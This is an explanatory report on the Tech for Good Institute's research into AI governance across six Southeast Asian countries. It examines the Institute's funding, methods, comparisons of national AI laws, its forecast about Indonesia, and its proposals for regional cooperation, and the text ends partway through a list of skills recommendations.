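# The Tech for Good Institute's research on AI governance in Southeast Asia

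## What is the Tech for Good Institute, and how does it produce its research on AI?

The Tech for Good Institute is a non-profit policy research institute that studies how Southeast Asian governments regulate digital technology. AI has become one of its main subjects. Grab, a company whose app sells rides, deliveries and financial services in eight Southeast Asian countries, launched the Institute on 4 October 2021 (Tech for Good Institute, *Join us on Day 1*, 2021). The Institute publishes an annual report on six countries, shorter policy briefs, articles by outside experts and summaries of its meetings with officials and companies.

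### People and money

Arifah Sharifuddin is the Institute Director, and Ilaria Chan chairs the board. Ming Tan, the founding executive director, came from an arm of Singapore's intellectual property office and is now a senior fellow. Senior officials took an interest from the start. The photograph that Grab (2021) released with its announcement of the Institute's launch shows Singapore's communications minister and the head of the country's media and telecoms regulator beside a co-founder of Grab. The Institute launched with a report, produced with the consultancy Bain & Company, on the platform economy, which is Grab's own line of business.

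Grab's job advertisement *Institute Director, Tech for Good Institute* says the company provides an annual base grant, IT systems and human-resources support. It also says the Institute operates autonomously, with its own legal structure, constitution and board, and that the executive team reports to that board. However, Ilaria Chan chaired the board while also serving as Grab's Group Advisor on Tech & Social Impact, according to the Milken Institute's speaker biography *Ilaria Chan*. She still chaired the board in late 2025, though the Tech for Good Institute's announcements from that time mention no post at Grab.

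The Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth, the payment company's philanthropic arm, became the Institute's second backer on 24 October 2025. It agreed to support the Institute's core operations and research agenda, while Grab would continue to contribute in-kind resources and infrastructure (Tech for Good Institute, 2025). In the announcement, the Institute did not give the amount of the new funding or say whether Grab's annual cash grant would continue.

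### The six countries and their rules

The Institute compares Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam, and calls them the SEA-6. All six belong to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which was founded on 8 August 1967 (ASEAN, 2026). The comparison excludes the other five members (Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Timor-Leste). ASEAN's governments negotiate agreements and issue joint guidance, but national governments set most of the rules that technology companies must obey.

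Some of those rules are binding law, which an agency can enforce by refusing a licence, inspecting a firm or punishing a breach. Vietnam's AI Law, the first standalone AI statute in Southeast Asia, is one example. Other rules are soft law, meaning guidelines, frameworks and codes that carry no legal penalty, such as Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI. A company may follow soft law because its customers expect it to, or because it thinks the guidance will eventually become law.

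A binding law can take effect before the body needed to apply it exists. Indonesia's Personal Data Protection Law took full effect in 2024 and requires the government to set up a data protection authority. *From Framework to Implementation* (2026), a chart by the Tech for Good Institute's staff, shows that the regulation to create that authority was still a draft in mid-2026.

### The annual report

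The Tech for Good Institute publishes its main work on AI in a yearly report, now in its third edition. The first edition, *Evolution of Tech Regulation in the Digital Economy* (January 2024), describes practice in 2023 and aims to identify who regulates. It takes its definitions from the Tech Policy Design Centre at the Australian National University, which defines a tech regulator as any official, department or statutory body with the power to grant approvals, monitor compliance and enforce the rules. Most of the text is a directory of these regulators. The entry for Indonesia's competition commission, for example, gives its legal form (an independent agency), its founding law of 1999, how its nine commissioners are chosen, its mandate and its main publications.

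In that first survey, the Institute found that the common concerns were competition, consumer protection, personal data and cybersecurity. A year later, AI headed the list. The Institute's second edition, *The Evolution of Tech Governance in Southeast Asia-6* (2025), again covers who regulates, and adds which policy areas gained prominence in 2024 and how governments approached them. The staff also replaced "regulation" with "governance" in the title, because they now wanted to cover the structures and processes of government as well as specific laws. This let them include voluntary frameworks and regulatory sandboxes, in which a firm tests a product under supervision and adapted rules. Much of the region's AI policy in 2024 took one of those forms and would not have appeared in a directory of enforcers.

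The third edition, launched in March 2026, reviews 2025. The Tech for Good Institute organised it along two dimensions, the governments' policy priorities and how governance itself evolved. The second dimension covers institutional reform, digital sovereignty and regional coordination.

### How the Institute makes it

The March 2025 edition has no methods chapter, so this account of how it was produced draws on its acknowledgements, chapter descriptions and references. The regional chapters are based on desk research using laws, government announcements, and surveys by other organisations. Local experts wrote the country chapters. The acknowledgements list eight outside partners, including a law academic at Singapore Management University, a fellow of the Institute of Strategic and International Studies in Malaysia, and two researchers at Indonesia's Center for Digital Society.

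Many of these people contribute repeatedly. The Institute's programme page, *Tech Governance in SEA*, lists a series of country articles for each year since 2024, most of them about the first half of that year, and several of the contributors also worked on the annual report. Using the same people helps a small institute follow six legal systems in several languages, but it also means that one or two people largely determine how the Institute portrays each country. Some work or have worked for the state. Anont Tanaset, who covers Thailand, is a policy specialist at NXPO, the Thai government's policy council for higher education, science, research and innovation. Nguyen Minh Thao, who covers Vietnam, has worked at two state economic institutes. Such contributors know how a ministry reached its decision, but they may be less free than a university lawyer to call it a mistake.

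The Institute then takes the finished report on tour. In 2026 it held a launch roundtable in each of the six countries.

| Date (2026) | City | Local partner | What the partner is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 March | Bangkok | NXPO | Thai government policy council |
| 25 March | Singapore | Centre for Digital Law, Singapore Management University | University research centre |
| 9 April | Hanoi | Academy of Policy and Development | Public university under the Ministry of Finance |
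| 12 May | Jakarta | Economic Research Institute for ASEAN and East Asia (ERIA) | International organisation |
| 21 May | Manila | Navarro Center for Competitiveness, Asian Institute of Management | Business school research centre |
| 11 June | Kuala Lumpur | Social and Economic Research Initiative | Malaysian research group |

The Singapore meeting shows the usual format. According to the SMU Centre for Digital Law's *Governing Frontier Technologies in Southeast Asia Roundtable* (2026), Keith Detros, the Institute's programme manager, presented the regional findings, and Lim How Khang, the university's expert and a contributor to the report, presented the national picture. Officials, company representatives and academics then talked behind closed doors. The report was already out, so these discussions could not correct it, but they supplied material for later work, including a staff article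 on the three priorities participants raised: sovereignty, safety and skilling.

### What the method can and cannot show

The reports show which agency holds which power, when each law passed, and which changes a well-placed local expert thought important. They do not measure whether companies behave differently once a rule is in force. The Institute asks readers to send in errors and omissions.

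Johanna Weaver, who directed the Australian centre behind the definitions, warned in the foreword to the first edition that each country organises itself differently, "so it is not possible to draw direct comparisons". The later editions do compare countries in prose, but the Institute has published no coding scheme or score of its own that would let another researcher repeat and check the comparisons. The AI readiness numbers in the March 2025 edition come from Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, but the Philippine news site Newsbytes.PH presented the country's low place in that ranking as the Institute's finding in *PH lags behind SE Asian neighbors in AI readiness*.

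The nearest thing to a coding scheme is the August 2026 chart that records Indonesia's missing data authority. In it the staff sort developments into three stages:

- **Framework:** a government sets policy direction, states principles or proposes rules.
- **Formalisation:** it adopts laws, assigns mandates and sets up governance mechanisms.
- **Implementation:** it applies the rules and updates them as needed.

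These one-line definitions are usable, but they leave borderline cases to judgement. A law that is in force but has no enforcement agency could sit in either of the last two stages. The selection of policies is a more important limitation, because the chart follows only one strand for each country: Vietnam's AI law, Singapore's AI frameworks and testing, Thailand's cloud-security standards, Indonesia's data protection authority, the Philippines' Internet Transactions Act and Malaysia's Online Safety Act. The chart cannot show whether Thailand is ahead of Malaysia on AI, because it includes neither country's AI policy. The staff say on the accompanying page, the Tech for Good Institute's *Infographic* (2026), that the chart is not exhaustive. It illustrates a shift from frameworks to implementation that the Institute had already identified, so it is not a test of that claim.

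### Three kinds of text

The Institute's website carries three kinds of text, some more authoritative than others. The Institute's own reports, briefs and staff articles give its position, though in its annual reports the Institute disclaims any warranty that the information is accurate or complete.

The views in guest articles are their authors' own. Guest articles are hard to distinguish from the Institute's own work at a glance, because each 2026 country article appears in a series with the Institute's branding and an introduction by its staff. The August 2026 article on Indonesia ends with a notice that its views and recommendations "are solely of the author" and do not necessarily reflect the Institute's. The byline is the surest way to tell the two apart, since staff sometimes write in these series too. For example, Detros and a colleague wrote the 2024 article on Singapore.

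The Tech for Good Institute's event summaries are its hardest publications to evaluate because they usually list who came and then report what "participants" said, without matching names to opinions. *Shaping AI governance in Malaysia* (2026) reports "broad agreement" that a Malaysian AI bill should fill real gaps and not duplicate existing law. Participants included Microsoft's director of government affairs and the deputy head of the government department for personal data protection. It matters a good deal which of them agreed, and how strongly, but the summary doesn't include this. Closed meetings probably make officials more candid, but they also prevent readers from learning who held which view.

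Sometimes the staff do not attribute a view even to "participants". The Tech for Good Institute's summary of the Singapore meeting, *Tech Governance in Southeast Asia* (2026), states that the region needs "adaptive legislation" supported by standards and training. It does not make clear whether this was the view of the attendees, who included people from OpenAI, Amazon and TikTok, or of the staff.

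### The founder's interest

Grab is subject to many of the rules that the Institute studies. The first edition already noted that transport regulators had extended their reach to ride-hailing. That edition and its successor both name Grab as founder and supporter, and both state that "Funders do not determine research findings", a commitment the Institute extends to its insights and recommendations. The commitment does not cover the choice of what to study, and the front matter of the two reports does not describe any procedure for subjects in which Grab has a stake.

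In an August guest article, *Governance Meets Reality*, Suleiman (2026), a researcher at the Center for Indonesian Policy Studies, reviewed Indonesia's digital rules at mid-year. One was an 8% cap on the commission that ride-hailing platforms take, down from a maximum of 20%. Few rules could affect Grab's income in Indonesia more directly. The article's summary calls the cap "proposed", but Suleiman writes in the body that a presidential regulation containing it has reportedly entered into force, though the official text has not appeared in the government's legal databases. It is therefore unclear how the cap applies to different business models, or whether platforms may still charge other fees.

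The article carries the notice about the author's views but does not mention Grab, and the page does not disclose that the ride-hailing company founded the publisher and still supports it.

The article's content gives little reason for suspicion. Suleiman does not argue against the cap, describes the new ride-hailing rules as "more driver-friendly", and reports that companies have publicly expressed support. Platforms and drivers alike would want an answer to the question about other fees. The article is just as balanced on new licensing and capital rules for payment providers, a field in which both Grab and Mastercard do business. The fault is the lack of disclosure, which a single sentence would have fixed. The Institute does name Grab as a partner in its press release for a Hanoi roundtable on transport and AI, *Mobility, Artificial Intelligence (AI), and Society* (2026). Even that wording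 is softer than in the March 2025 edition, where the Institute said that Grab had founded it. In its 2026 press releases, it says that it "works in partnership with" the Mastercard Center and Grab.

Any slant in the AI research would more likely show in general preferences than in the treatment of a particular rule. The staff wrote in the March 2025 edition that regulatory clarity and interoperability are vital for attracting investment and cutting companies' operating costs. Grab, which operates in eight countries, benefits from both. Many people with no stake in Grab hold the same view, so the company's funding is a reason to check the argument rather than dismiss it.

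### Reach

Public bodies do take the Institute seriously enough to work with it. The Philippine Department of Information and Communications Technology co-hosted a public launch of the second edition in July 2025, according to the Tech for Good Institute's *Evolution of Tech Governance in Southeast Asia* (2025). The Asian Development Bank, which lends to governments across the region, republished that edition on its Southeast Asian knowledge site and was still adding the Institute's work in December 2026. The bank's profile there, ADB's *Tech for Good Institute*, discloses that the Institute was "seed funded by Grab". Detros also presented the first edition's research at the bank's policy dialogues, in slides titled *Policy Innovation in the Digital Age* (2024).

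At the 2026 launches in Bangkok and Hanoi, the Institute's state partners praised the collaboration and the research. They did not credit the Institute with changing any law, either in NXPO's remarks quoted in Thailand4's *NXPO and TFGI Launch Regional Report, Shaping Thailand's Frontier Tech Governance Agenda* (2026) or in the Academy of Policy and Development's remarks in the Tech for Good Institute's *The Evolution of Tech Governance in Southeast Asia* (2026).

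## How does the Institute compare AI regulation in the six countries?

The Institute compares the six countries mostly in prose, asking what the governments want in each policy area, which agency is in charge, and which legal tool it uses. In the March 2025 edition, the Institute found that the governments shared three priorities in 2024: AI governance, cybersecurity and data protection, and safety and trust in online business. On AI, all six wanted to attract investment while limiting misuse, but they chose different instruments, and none had a binding AI law. Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand issued guidelines, the Philippines and Vietnam concentrated on strategy, research and training, and Indonesia was drafting a regulation.

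ASEAN's own rules were no stricter. It released its Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024, with seven principles including transparency, fairness and accountability, and added guidance on generative AI in January 2025. Both are voluntary and have no enforcement mechanism, as the Washington think tank CSIS points out in *Beyond the Matrix*.

By late 2026, Vietnam had a binding law and three of the other governments were drafting one.

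| Country | Main AI instrument in 2024 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Draft AI regulation, plus a voluntary ethics circular from 2023 | Two presidential regulations, still pending in July |
| Malaysia | National Guidelines on AI Governance and Ethics (voluntary) | AI Governance Bill in drafting, due in parliament in early 2027 |
| Philippines | National AI Strategy Roadmap 2.0 | No general AI law; a national AI Governance Framework in preparation at mid-year |
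| Singapore | Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI (voluntary) | A further voluntary framework, for agentic AI, since January |
| Thailand | Guidelines for executives and for organisations using generative AI (voluntary) | Draft AI Act; public consultation closed on 14 August |
| Vietnam | A directive on training and a strategy for AI applications | AI Law in force, with an implementing decree |

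### Vietnam and the three stages

Vietnam most clearly illustrates the three stages (framework, formalisation and implementation) in the Institute's August 2026 chart. According to the Institute, the government included a chapter on AI in a draft Digital Technology Industry Law in 2024. This belongs to the framework stage, which includes proposed rules. The National Assembly formalised the policy in 2025 by adopting a separate AI Law, No. 134/2025/QH15. The law came into force in 2026, and the government then issued Decree 142/2026, which details several articles and the measures for implementing them.

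It is less certain that Vietnam has reached the third stage, implementation, which the Institute defines as applying the rules in practice. A decree that fills in a statute's details could just as well count as formalisation. Vietnam can now enforce its AI law, but the chart lists no inspection, order or penalty under it. According to the Institute's press release, officials and companies at the Hanoi launch in April 2026 were still discussing how to put the law into effect, and Keith Detros urged the government to keep the implementing rules practical for small firms.

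Vietnam's law is risk-based, meaning it sorts AI systems by the harm they could do and sets stricter requirements for the riskier ones. The Tech for Good Institute's *Governing AI in Southeast Asia* (2026), a summary of a workshop for business leaders, describes the law as having four risk tiers. It doesn't name the tiers or explain what a company in each must do, so a reader cannot tell who bears the cost of the law or compare its tiers with the categories in the Indonesian and Thai drafts, which also sort systems by risk.

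### The forecast about Indonesia

In March 2025 the Institute's staff wrote that the absence of binding AI rules might change that year. They singled out Indonesia rather than Vietnam, expecting an Indonesian ministerial or presidential decree to introduce binding compliance measures in 2025. The Indonesian draft covered mandatory risk classification, liability and oversight of high-risk AI. Hafiz Noer and Irfan Dwi Putra of the Center for Digital Society, who wrote the edition's Indonesia chapter, thought it might also introduce penalties.

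The staff had reason to watch Indonesia, but they gave too little weight to Vietnam's draft law, which had a chapter on AI. For Vietnam, the edition's regional table of AI developments in 2024 lists only the training directive and the applications strategy, though the staff later chose the draft law as the country's 2024 entry in their chart.

Indonesia did not issue its AI regulation in 2025. By July 2026 it had two drafts, one on a national AI roadmap and one on AI ethics. In the guest article *Consolidation Without Completion*, Noer and Putra (2026) blamed the delay on prolonged talks between ministries and consultations with outside groups. They expected the president to enact both drafts by the end of 2026 if the ministries could agree.

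The plan had also become milder. The ethics draft borrows its risk classification from the EU AI Act, but Noer and Putra report that it relies more on self-assessment and voluntary compliance than on enforcement. They defend that choice, arguing that a strict regime could prove impossible to enforce. Indonesia's regulators are still building the capacity to oversee AI, and the country depends heavily on foreign AI tools and cloud services that its own law can barely reach. If the drafts pass in this form, Indonesia's rules will be formally binding but demand much less than the Institute predicted in 2025.

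The delay matters because the government plans to use AI to help decide which poor households qualify for cash transfers, and to plan menus and monitor hygiene in the national free-meals programme. Until the regulations pass, officials must rely on data protection law, the law on electronic transactions and rules for particular sectors. Noer and Putra argue that the two laws do not account for newer risks, such as AI agents whose decisions an institution cannot audit. They add that the two draft regulations, written in 2025, already risk falling behind the technology.

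### Drafts in Thailand and Malaysia

Thailand's draft AI Act would give a regulator stronger powers than Indonesia's draft appears to. Anont Tanaset, the policy specialist at NXPO, describes the Act in his August 2026 guest article. It would restrict discriminatory profiling and covert manipulation, and would require companies to disclose AI-generated content, including deepfakes. Government bodies would have to assess the ethical impact of their AI systems and list the systems in a public register. The Act would also give a National AI Committee statutory powers.

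The Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA) would enforce the act. It could order a company to correct a problem, suspend a service or block an AI system. ETDA helped write Thailand's voluntary guidelines in 2024, so it would move from advising companies to policing them. The public consultation ran from 9 July to 14 August 2026, and the next step was review by the Cabinet.

Malaysia is at an earlier stage, as its government has not yet introduced a bill in parliament. The planned AI Governance Bill would regulate developers and deployers throughout an AI system's life, according to The Star's *AI ecosystem to get new legal framework* (2026). On 10 September, Digital Minister Gobind Singh Deo expected to introduce it that quarter or by the first quarter of 2027 at the latest, according to The Star's *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027* (2026). On 5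 October he spoke only of early 2027, and said high-risk systems would face stricter safety controls, testing and human oversight, according to The Star's *Gobind* (2026).

Gobind gave parliament more detail on 24 November, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026). The bill would set up a system for reporting AI incidents, so that the government can spot patterns of harm and adjust its safeguards. The government would connect this system to existing channels in each sector and coordinate with the health and family ministries. The risks he named included that children may become emotionally dependent on chatbots. The Institute's summary of its June roundtable says participants wanted the bill to define how AI incident reports would fit with the existing duties to report cyberattacks and data breaches, so that firms would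 not have to report twice.

Malaysia created an AI office before it wrote its AI law. The government set up the National AI Office on 12 December 2024 and relaunched it in July 2026 as AI Malaysia, a permanent body under the Digital Ministry, according to Xinhua's *Technology, AI advances must be balanced with human values, national identity* (2026). From the start, the office had to both bring in AI investment and support governance. In the March 2025 edition, the Institute contrasts two ways of handling these jobs. Thailand gives regulation to ETDA and industry promotion to a separate agency, while Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) does both. The Institute presents these as different models and doesn't say which works better. That question would be useful to pursue in Malaysia, where the new law could add to the work of an office that also has to attract investors.

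### Singapore and the Philippines

Singapore has no general AI law and has not been trying to write one. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation proposed a framework for generative AI, which the government finalised in May 2024. It covers nine areas, and more than 70 companies, audit firms, agencies and other organisations endorsed it. In January 2026 the digital minister announced another framework, this one for agentic AI, meaning systems that plan, reason and act on a user's behalf. The Institute describes it as the first of its kind from any country.

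According to the Institute's summary of its Singapore roundtable, an AI law gives companies a reference point, shows political commitment and helps agencies coordinate, but it can also be hard to scope, reach too far and go out of date quickly. Singapore therefore combines voluntary frameworks with testing tools and technical standards, and revises them as the technology changes. Companies can ignore a voluntary framework without penalty, though, and the summary gives no evidence on how many follow Singapore's.

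The three-stage scheme works best for a government that is moving toward a law, and it fits Singapore poorly. Companies there have had official AI guidance since 2019, and in 2025 the country ran a pilot to test real AI products. But because the Institute's definitions place a set of principles in the framework stage, Singapore could appear to have made no progress between publishing principles in 2024 and doing so again in 2026.

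The Philippines may be moving toward Singapore's approach, though its institutions are less settled. At a May 2026 discussion in Manila, officials, companies and researchers agreed that the country needed a coherent governance framework more urgently than a comprehensive AI law, according to the Tech for Good Institute's *Managing the digital resilience in the Philippines* (2026). They worried mainly that a detailed law could be obsolete before it took effect. They also complained that the government was already running several AI strategies at once with no common plan for carrying them out.

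The Philippine planning department was preparing an AI Governance Framework to fix this. In June, the Institute called the framework "upcoming". In late July, it wrote that the Philippines had "formulated" one but did not say whether the government had adopted it. Meanwhile, agencies are applying existing law to AI. For example, the privacy regulator has issued an advisory under the Data Privacy Act.

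### Has the region moved from design to enforcement?

The main finding of the 2026 edition is that governments "are moving from designing frameworks to enforcing them", as Arifah Sharifuddin put it in *Southeast Asia's New Phase of Digital Governance* (2026), the Tech for Good Institute's press release for the Kuala Lumpur launch. The Institute's web summary dates the change to 2025 and points to stronger enforcement agencies, clearer compliance deadlines and more defined penalties. It describes this shift in AI as well as in online safety, cybersecurity and platforms.

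The claim is too strong for AI. Vietnam adopted its law in 2025 but did not bring it into force until 2026, so none of the six countries was enforcing a general AI law in 2025, the year the edition reviews. In mid-2026, only Vietnam could enforce one. The Institute described the situation quite differently in the July workshop summary, a month after the Kuala Lumpur launch. It wrote that comprehensive AI laws were lacking across the six markets, with Vietnam furthest ahead, and that companies were working under privacy and security statutes "inadequate to address AI-specific risks".

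The web summary also makes the narrower claim that governments have moved from ethical principles and voluntary guidance on AI "towards more binding regulation". The Vietnamese law and the drafts in Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia support this claim. Singapore is an exception, and the Philippines may turn out to be another.

The claim holds better for cybersecurity and platforms, where several binding rules have taken effect. The Institute's chart shows three of them:

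- Malaysia's parliament passed its online safety bill in 2024. The bill became law in 2025 and came into force in 2026 with four sets of supporting regulations.
- The Philippines issued the implementing rules for its Internet Transactions Act in 2024 and brought the act fully into force in 2025, after an 18-month transition.
- Thailand adopted security standards for cloud systems in 2024 and brought them into force in 2026.

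Indonesia, which still lacks its data protection authority, is the counterexample in the same chart.

These entries mostly record laws starting to apply, so Thailand's campaign against online scams is better evidence of enforcement. According to Tanaset, by mid-2026 the authorities had seized or frozen about 24 billion baht (roughly US$720 million), arrested 29,233 suspects and blocked some 300,000 phone numbers. He also reports that cases fell by 69.2% and losses by 87.3%. The arrests and seizures show a government using its powers, but the falls are harder to interpret because Tanaset does not give the periods he is comparing or consider other causes, and he works for a state policy council.

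Even in Thailand, some measures are voluntary or not yet final. Competition guidelines for online marketplaces took effect in March 2026, but an ETDA notice on merchant fees only encourages platforms to publish them clearly, and an amendment to the Cybersecurity Act was still out for consultation. Tanaset titles the section on cybersecurity and data "Enforcement Ahead of Law", almost the reverse of the order of the Institute's three stages.

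The web summary's presentation of 2025 as the turning point is also doubtful, because the change looks gradual in data protection and online crime. In the March 2025 edition, the Institute wrote that countries "shifted toward stricter enforcement mechanisms" on data protection in 2024. Singapore's Online Criminal Harms Act, which lets authorities issue orders against criminal activity online, came fully into effect in February 2024.

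Platform rules probably moved faster because governments could use regulators they already had. Malaysia's communications commission was already licensing companies when the government extended the system in August 2024 to social media and messaging services with at least eight million users in the country. Failing to apply for a licence can lead to fines or imprisonment, and the Online Safety Act builds on the same licences. AI developers have no comparable licence, so a general AI law has to create more of the regulatory system itself.

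### The readiness scores

The March 2025 edition also ranks the six countries by their scores in Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index for 2024. It lists the scores as 82.25 for Singapore, 71.40 for Malaysia, 66.17 for Thailand, 65.85 for Indonesia, 61.42 for Vietnam and 58.51 for the Philippines. Singapore came second in the world, behind the United States, and all six countries were above the global average.

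The Institute credits Oxford Insights for the ranking, both in its text and under its chart. Newsbytes.PH omitted the credit when it reported that the Institute had "found" the Philippines trailing its neighbours, which made the ranking look like the Institute's own research. The Oxford Insights index is the better source for citing a score.

The scores are a poor guide to how strictly a country regulates AI. Vietnam ranked fifth of the six but was the first to adopt a binding AI law, while top-ranked Singapore has none.

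The edition's figures on companies' use of AI also need care. In the regional chapter, the staff cite a 2024 study by the consultancy Kearney, which found that half of businesses were piloting AI and only 15% were using it on a larger scale. The Thailand chapter cites two Thai state agencies for an adoption rate of 73.3% among the country's organisations. The surveys may well count different things, since a firm running a small trial could count as an adopter in one but not the other. The edition does not reconcile them, so a reader cannot tell from these figures whether Thailand is far ahead of the region.

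## What does the Institute recommend to governments?

The Institute wants the six governments to bring their AI rules closer together, train workers jointly and put their AI agencies in regular contact. It recommends these steps in *Promoting Regional Cooperation for Responsible AI Deployment*, a policy brief of 6 November 2025 that builds on the March 2025 edition of its annual report.

### The diagnosis

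In its summary of the brief, the Institute reports that only 15% of organisations in the six countries have deployed AI at scale, while 30% are still planning. It says 85% have trouble finding AI staff, especially for mid-level and senior posts. Finance and e-commerce are ahead of manufacturing and traditional industries. The Institute warns that the region could therefore miss out on part of an economic gain of up to US$1 trillion by 2030. It adds that no country can manage problems such as deepfakes, disinformation and regulatory arbitrage alone. In regulatory arbitrage, a company operates from wherever the rules are weakest.

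The summary gives no sources for these figures. The 15% matches the result of Kearney's 2024 study, which the March 2025 edition cites, so it probably comes from there. The origin of the 85% is unclear.

Other estimates differ widely. *The Balancing Act*, a July 2026 guest article by Woo and Yeoh from Malaysia's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, cites a McKinsey study in which nearly half of the region's firms were scaling AI or had already done so, and a Google report that puts AI's possible contribution to the economy at up to US$270 billion, about a quarter of the Institute's figure. The adoption figures may differ because adoption has risen since 2024, or because a firm that has begun to scale AI may not yet be using it "at scale". But if nearly half of firms are already expanding their use of AI, governments have less reason to promote adoption and more reason to supervise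 it.

### The four proposals

The Institute wants national AI frameworks to be interoperable, so that different rules can work together. Each government would align its framework with the ASEAN Guide and the OECD's AI Principles, then agree with the others on risk classes, incident response and assurance (checks that a system works as its maker claims). This would close gaps between countries' rules and spare companies duplicate work. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, lists similar measures and adds mutual recognition, under which one country accepts another's approvals or test results.

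But the ASEAN Guide and the OECD text state principles, and two governments can both endorse fairness yet disagree about whether a credit-scoring tool is high-risk. The Institute does not say in its summary whose risk classes would become the common ones, or who would decide. Vietnam wrote its own four risk tiers into law five weeks after the brief came out, so its neighbours must now either follow them or persuade Vietnam to change them.

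The Institute also recommends that governments and companies work together to write separate guidelines for finance, healthcare and manufacturing, including standard impact assessments and reporting systems. Finance is the easiest place to start, because its regulators already license and inspect firms. Woo and Yeoh note that Indonesia's Financial Services Authority has issued AI guidelines for banks. Writing for the SEACEN Centre, which serves the region's central banks, Chadwick, Liu and colleagues (2026) advise central banks to list their AI uses, classify them by risk and set expectations for the firms they supervise.

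The case for guidelines is weaker in manufacturing. Factories may lag because they lack staff or money, and the Institute gives no evidence in its summary that guidelines would help. It also does not say whether the guidelines would be binding or how governments would stop companies from writing lenient rules for themselves.

To address the staff shortage, the Institute recommends that the six countries invest jointly in training and create regional certificates. An employer in Manila could then trust a qualification earned in Hanoi. The summary does not cover how governments would split the cost, who would set the standard, or whether a certificate would help its holder get a work permit. Cost is a serious obstacle because a certificate that employers accept everywhere makes it easier for workers to leave. If Indonesia trains engineers who then move to Singapore for higher pay, Indonesian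 taxpayers have subsidised Singapore's workforce. The Institute mentions the risk of brain drain in a later brief, *Strengthening Labour Mobility for Southeast Asia’s Young Workforce Amidst AI-Driven Transformation* (2026).

The last proposal is a standing network of national AI offices through which governments would coordinate their responses. The offices would meet regularly, carry out joint assessments and agree on protocols for mutual recognition. But they have different powers, and an office that only coordinates policy cannot promise that a separate enforcement agency will accept a foreign test report. ASEAN already has a working group on AI governance and is setting up an AI Safety Network. The Institute does not explain in its summary how another network would fit in, or what would happen if a government declined to join. That government would probably face no consequences, since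 ASEAN works by consensus and the proposal includes no penalty.

Most of this is uncontroversial among the region's policy researchers. ASEAN (2025) had already published a Responsible AI Roadmap for 2025–2030 that aims to align national efforts with regional commitments, and Brookings, a Washington think tank, also urges ASEAN to harmonise its members' approaches. Getting governments to act is harder. An interviewee in GovInsider's *Can ASEAN unify its AI governance?* says that the regional architecture is in place, but that countries lack the political will and capacity to implement it.

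### An illustration: one credit-scoring tool, two countries

Suppose, in a simplified example, that a firm in Singapore makes an AI tool that scores loan applicants and sells it to banks in Singapore and Vietnam. Vietnam's law can apply to firms based abroad, according to Hogan Lovells' *Vietnam’s AI law now in force* (2026), so the firm can't assume it is exempt. It must work out which of the four tiers its tool belongs to. Assume the tool is high-risk and needs an assessment before sale. The bank in Singapore also asks for a test report based on the national voluntary framework, so the firm pays for two sets of tests and documents. If the tool fails, the firm may have to report the failure in two formats.

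With common risk classes, the firm would know from the start that both countries treat credit scoring as high-risk, and it could prepare one set of documents. Vietnam could still require a second assessment by its own assessor. Mutual recognition would remove that requirement, because Vietnam's regulator would accept a report from an approved tester in Singapore.

Some of the duplication is worth keeping. A test showing that the tool treats Singaporean applicants fairly is little evidence that it treats Vietnamese applicants fairly, since their incomes and credit histories may differ considerably. Mutual recognition is better suited to checks on security or record-keeping than to checks for bias. Vietnam would also need a reason to trust Singapore's testers. Otherwise firms could take their tools to the most lenient tester in the region, which would be a new form of the arbitrage the Institute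 wants to prevent. Neither common classes nor mutual recognition would settle where the firm may store Vietnamese borrowers' data.

### National control and regional rules

Digital sovereignty includes deciding where data may be stored. The Tech for Good Institute defines it as a nation's ability "to shape its own digital destiny", from data to infrastructure to new technologies. In its summary of the 2026 edition, the Institute calls the balance between sovereign control and interoperable regional systems the region's central governance tension. Governments are paying for national clouds and supercomputing centres while negotiating rules that would let data and services cross borders. The Institute expects the region's digital market to stay fragmented if governments manage this balance badly.

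Malaysia's National Sovereign AI Cloud is an expensive example. The Tech for Good Institute put its budget at 2 billion ringgit (US$496 million) in June 2026 and at about US$460 million a month later, probably because it converted the same sum at a different exchange rate. The government also wants Malaysia to become a regional cloud hub by 2030. These aims conflict, because a hub needs customers from neighbouring countries to keep their data in Malaysia. If those countries apply the same reasoning as Malaysia, they will want their data kept at home.

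Thailand's ThaiLLM poses less of a problem for regional cooperation. It is a language model trained on more than 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Thai text, including government documents, research and legal texts. It meets a need because models trained mainly on other languages often handle the region's languages poorly. Woo and Yeoh warn that this can lead to bias and gaps in safety. ThaiLLM does not stop anyone in Thailand from using a foreign model, and it would become a barrier only if the government required its use or wrote technical rules that other models could not meet.

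Singapore and Indonesia reject the idea that sovereignty means building everything at home. *Singapore and Indonesia call for a pragmatic approach to AI sovereignty* (Marketing-Interactive, 2026) reports that both governments argued for pragmatic technology choices and harmonised rules at a summit in Jakarta in June 2026. The Institute, too, correctly observes that sovereignty means different things in different countries, but this does not help a finance minister decide whether to spend half a billion dollars on a national cloud.

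### What DEFA settles

ASEAN's members signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) in Manila on 14 November 2026, after three years of negotiations. *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026) describes DEFA as legally binding, with common rules on digital trade, data flows, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI. The agreement takes effect 180 days after signing, in mid-May 2027.

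The rules on data may be the most useful part for AI companies. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, told reporters that countries ready to let data flow in a particular sector could go ahead together, and others could join later. Vietnam and Singapore, for example, might agree on financial data without waiting for the rest of ASEAN. Any such agreement would be subject to safeguards for privacy, business confidentiality and national security, which leave governments considerable room to keep data in their own countries.

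DEFA is unlikely to give the credit-scoring firm a single set of AI rules. The early projects Gan described are digital payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents. Cepeda reports no plan for common AI risk classes or for mutual recognition of AI tests. That work may fall to Singapore, which chairs ASEAN in 2027. *Singapore to advance AI agenda as Asean chair* (Goh, 2026) reports that the country will seek to align the region's approaches to AI governance.

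### Workers and small firms

In 2026 the Institute gave more detailed advice on skills. A brief published in May, the Tech for Good Institute's *The Experience Dividend*, deals with workers aged 35 to 54, whose experience may lose value as AI changes their jobs. The Institute found that many programmes train and certify these workers but do little to help them find a new job. It recommends three changes:

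- Training programmes should include career coaching, information about the labour market and job placement.
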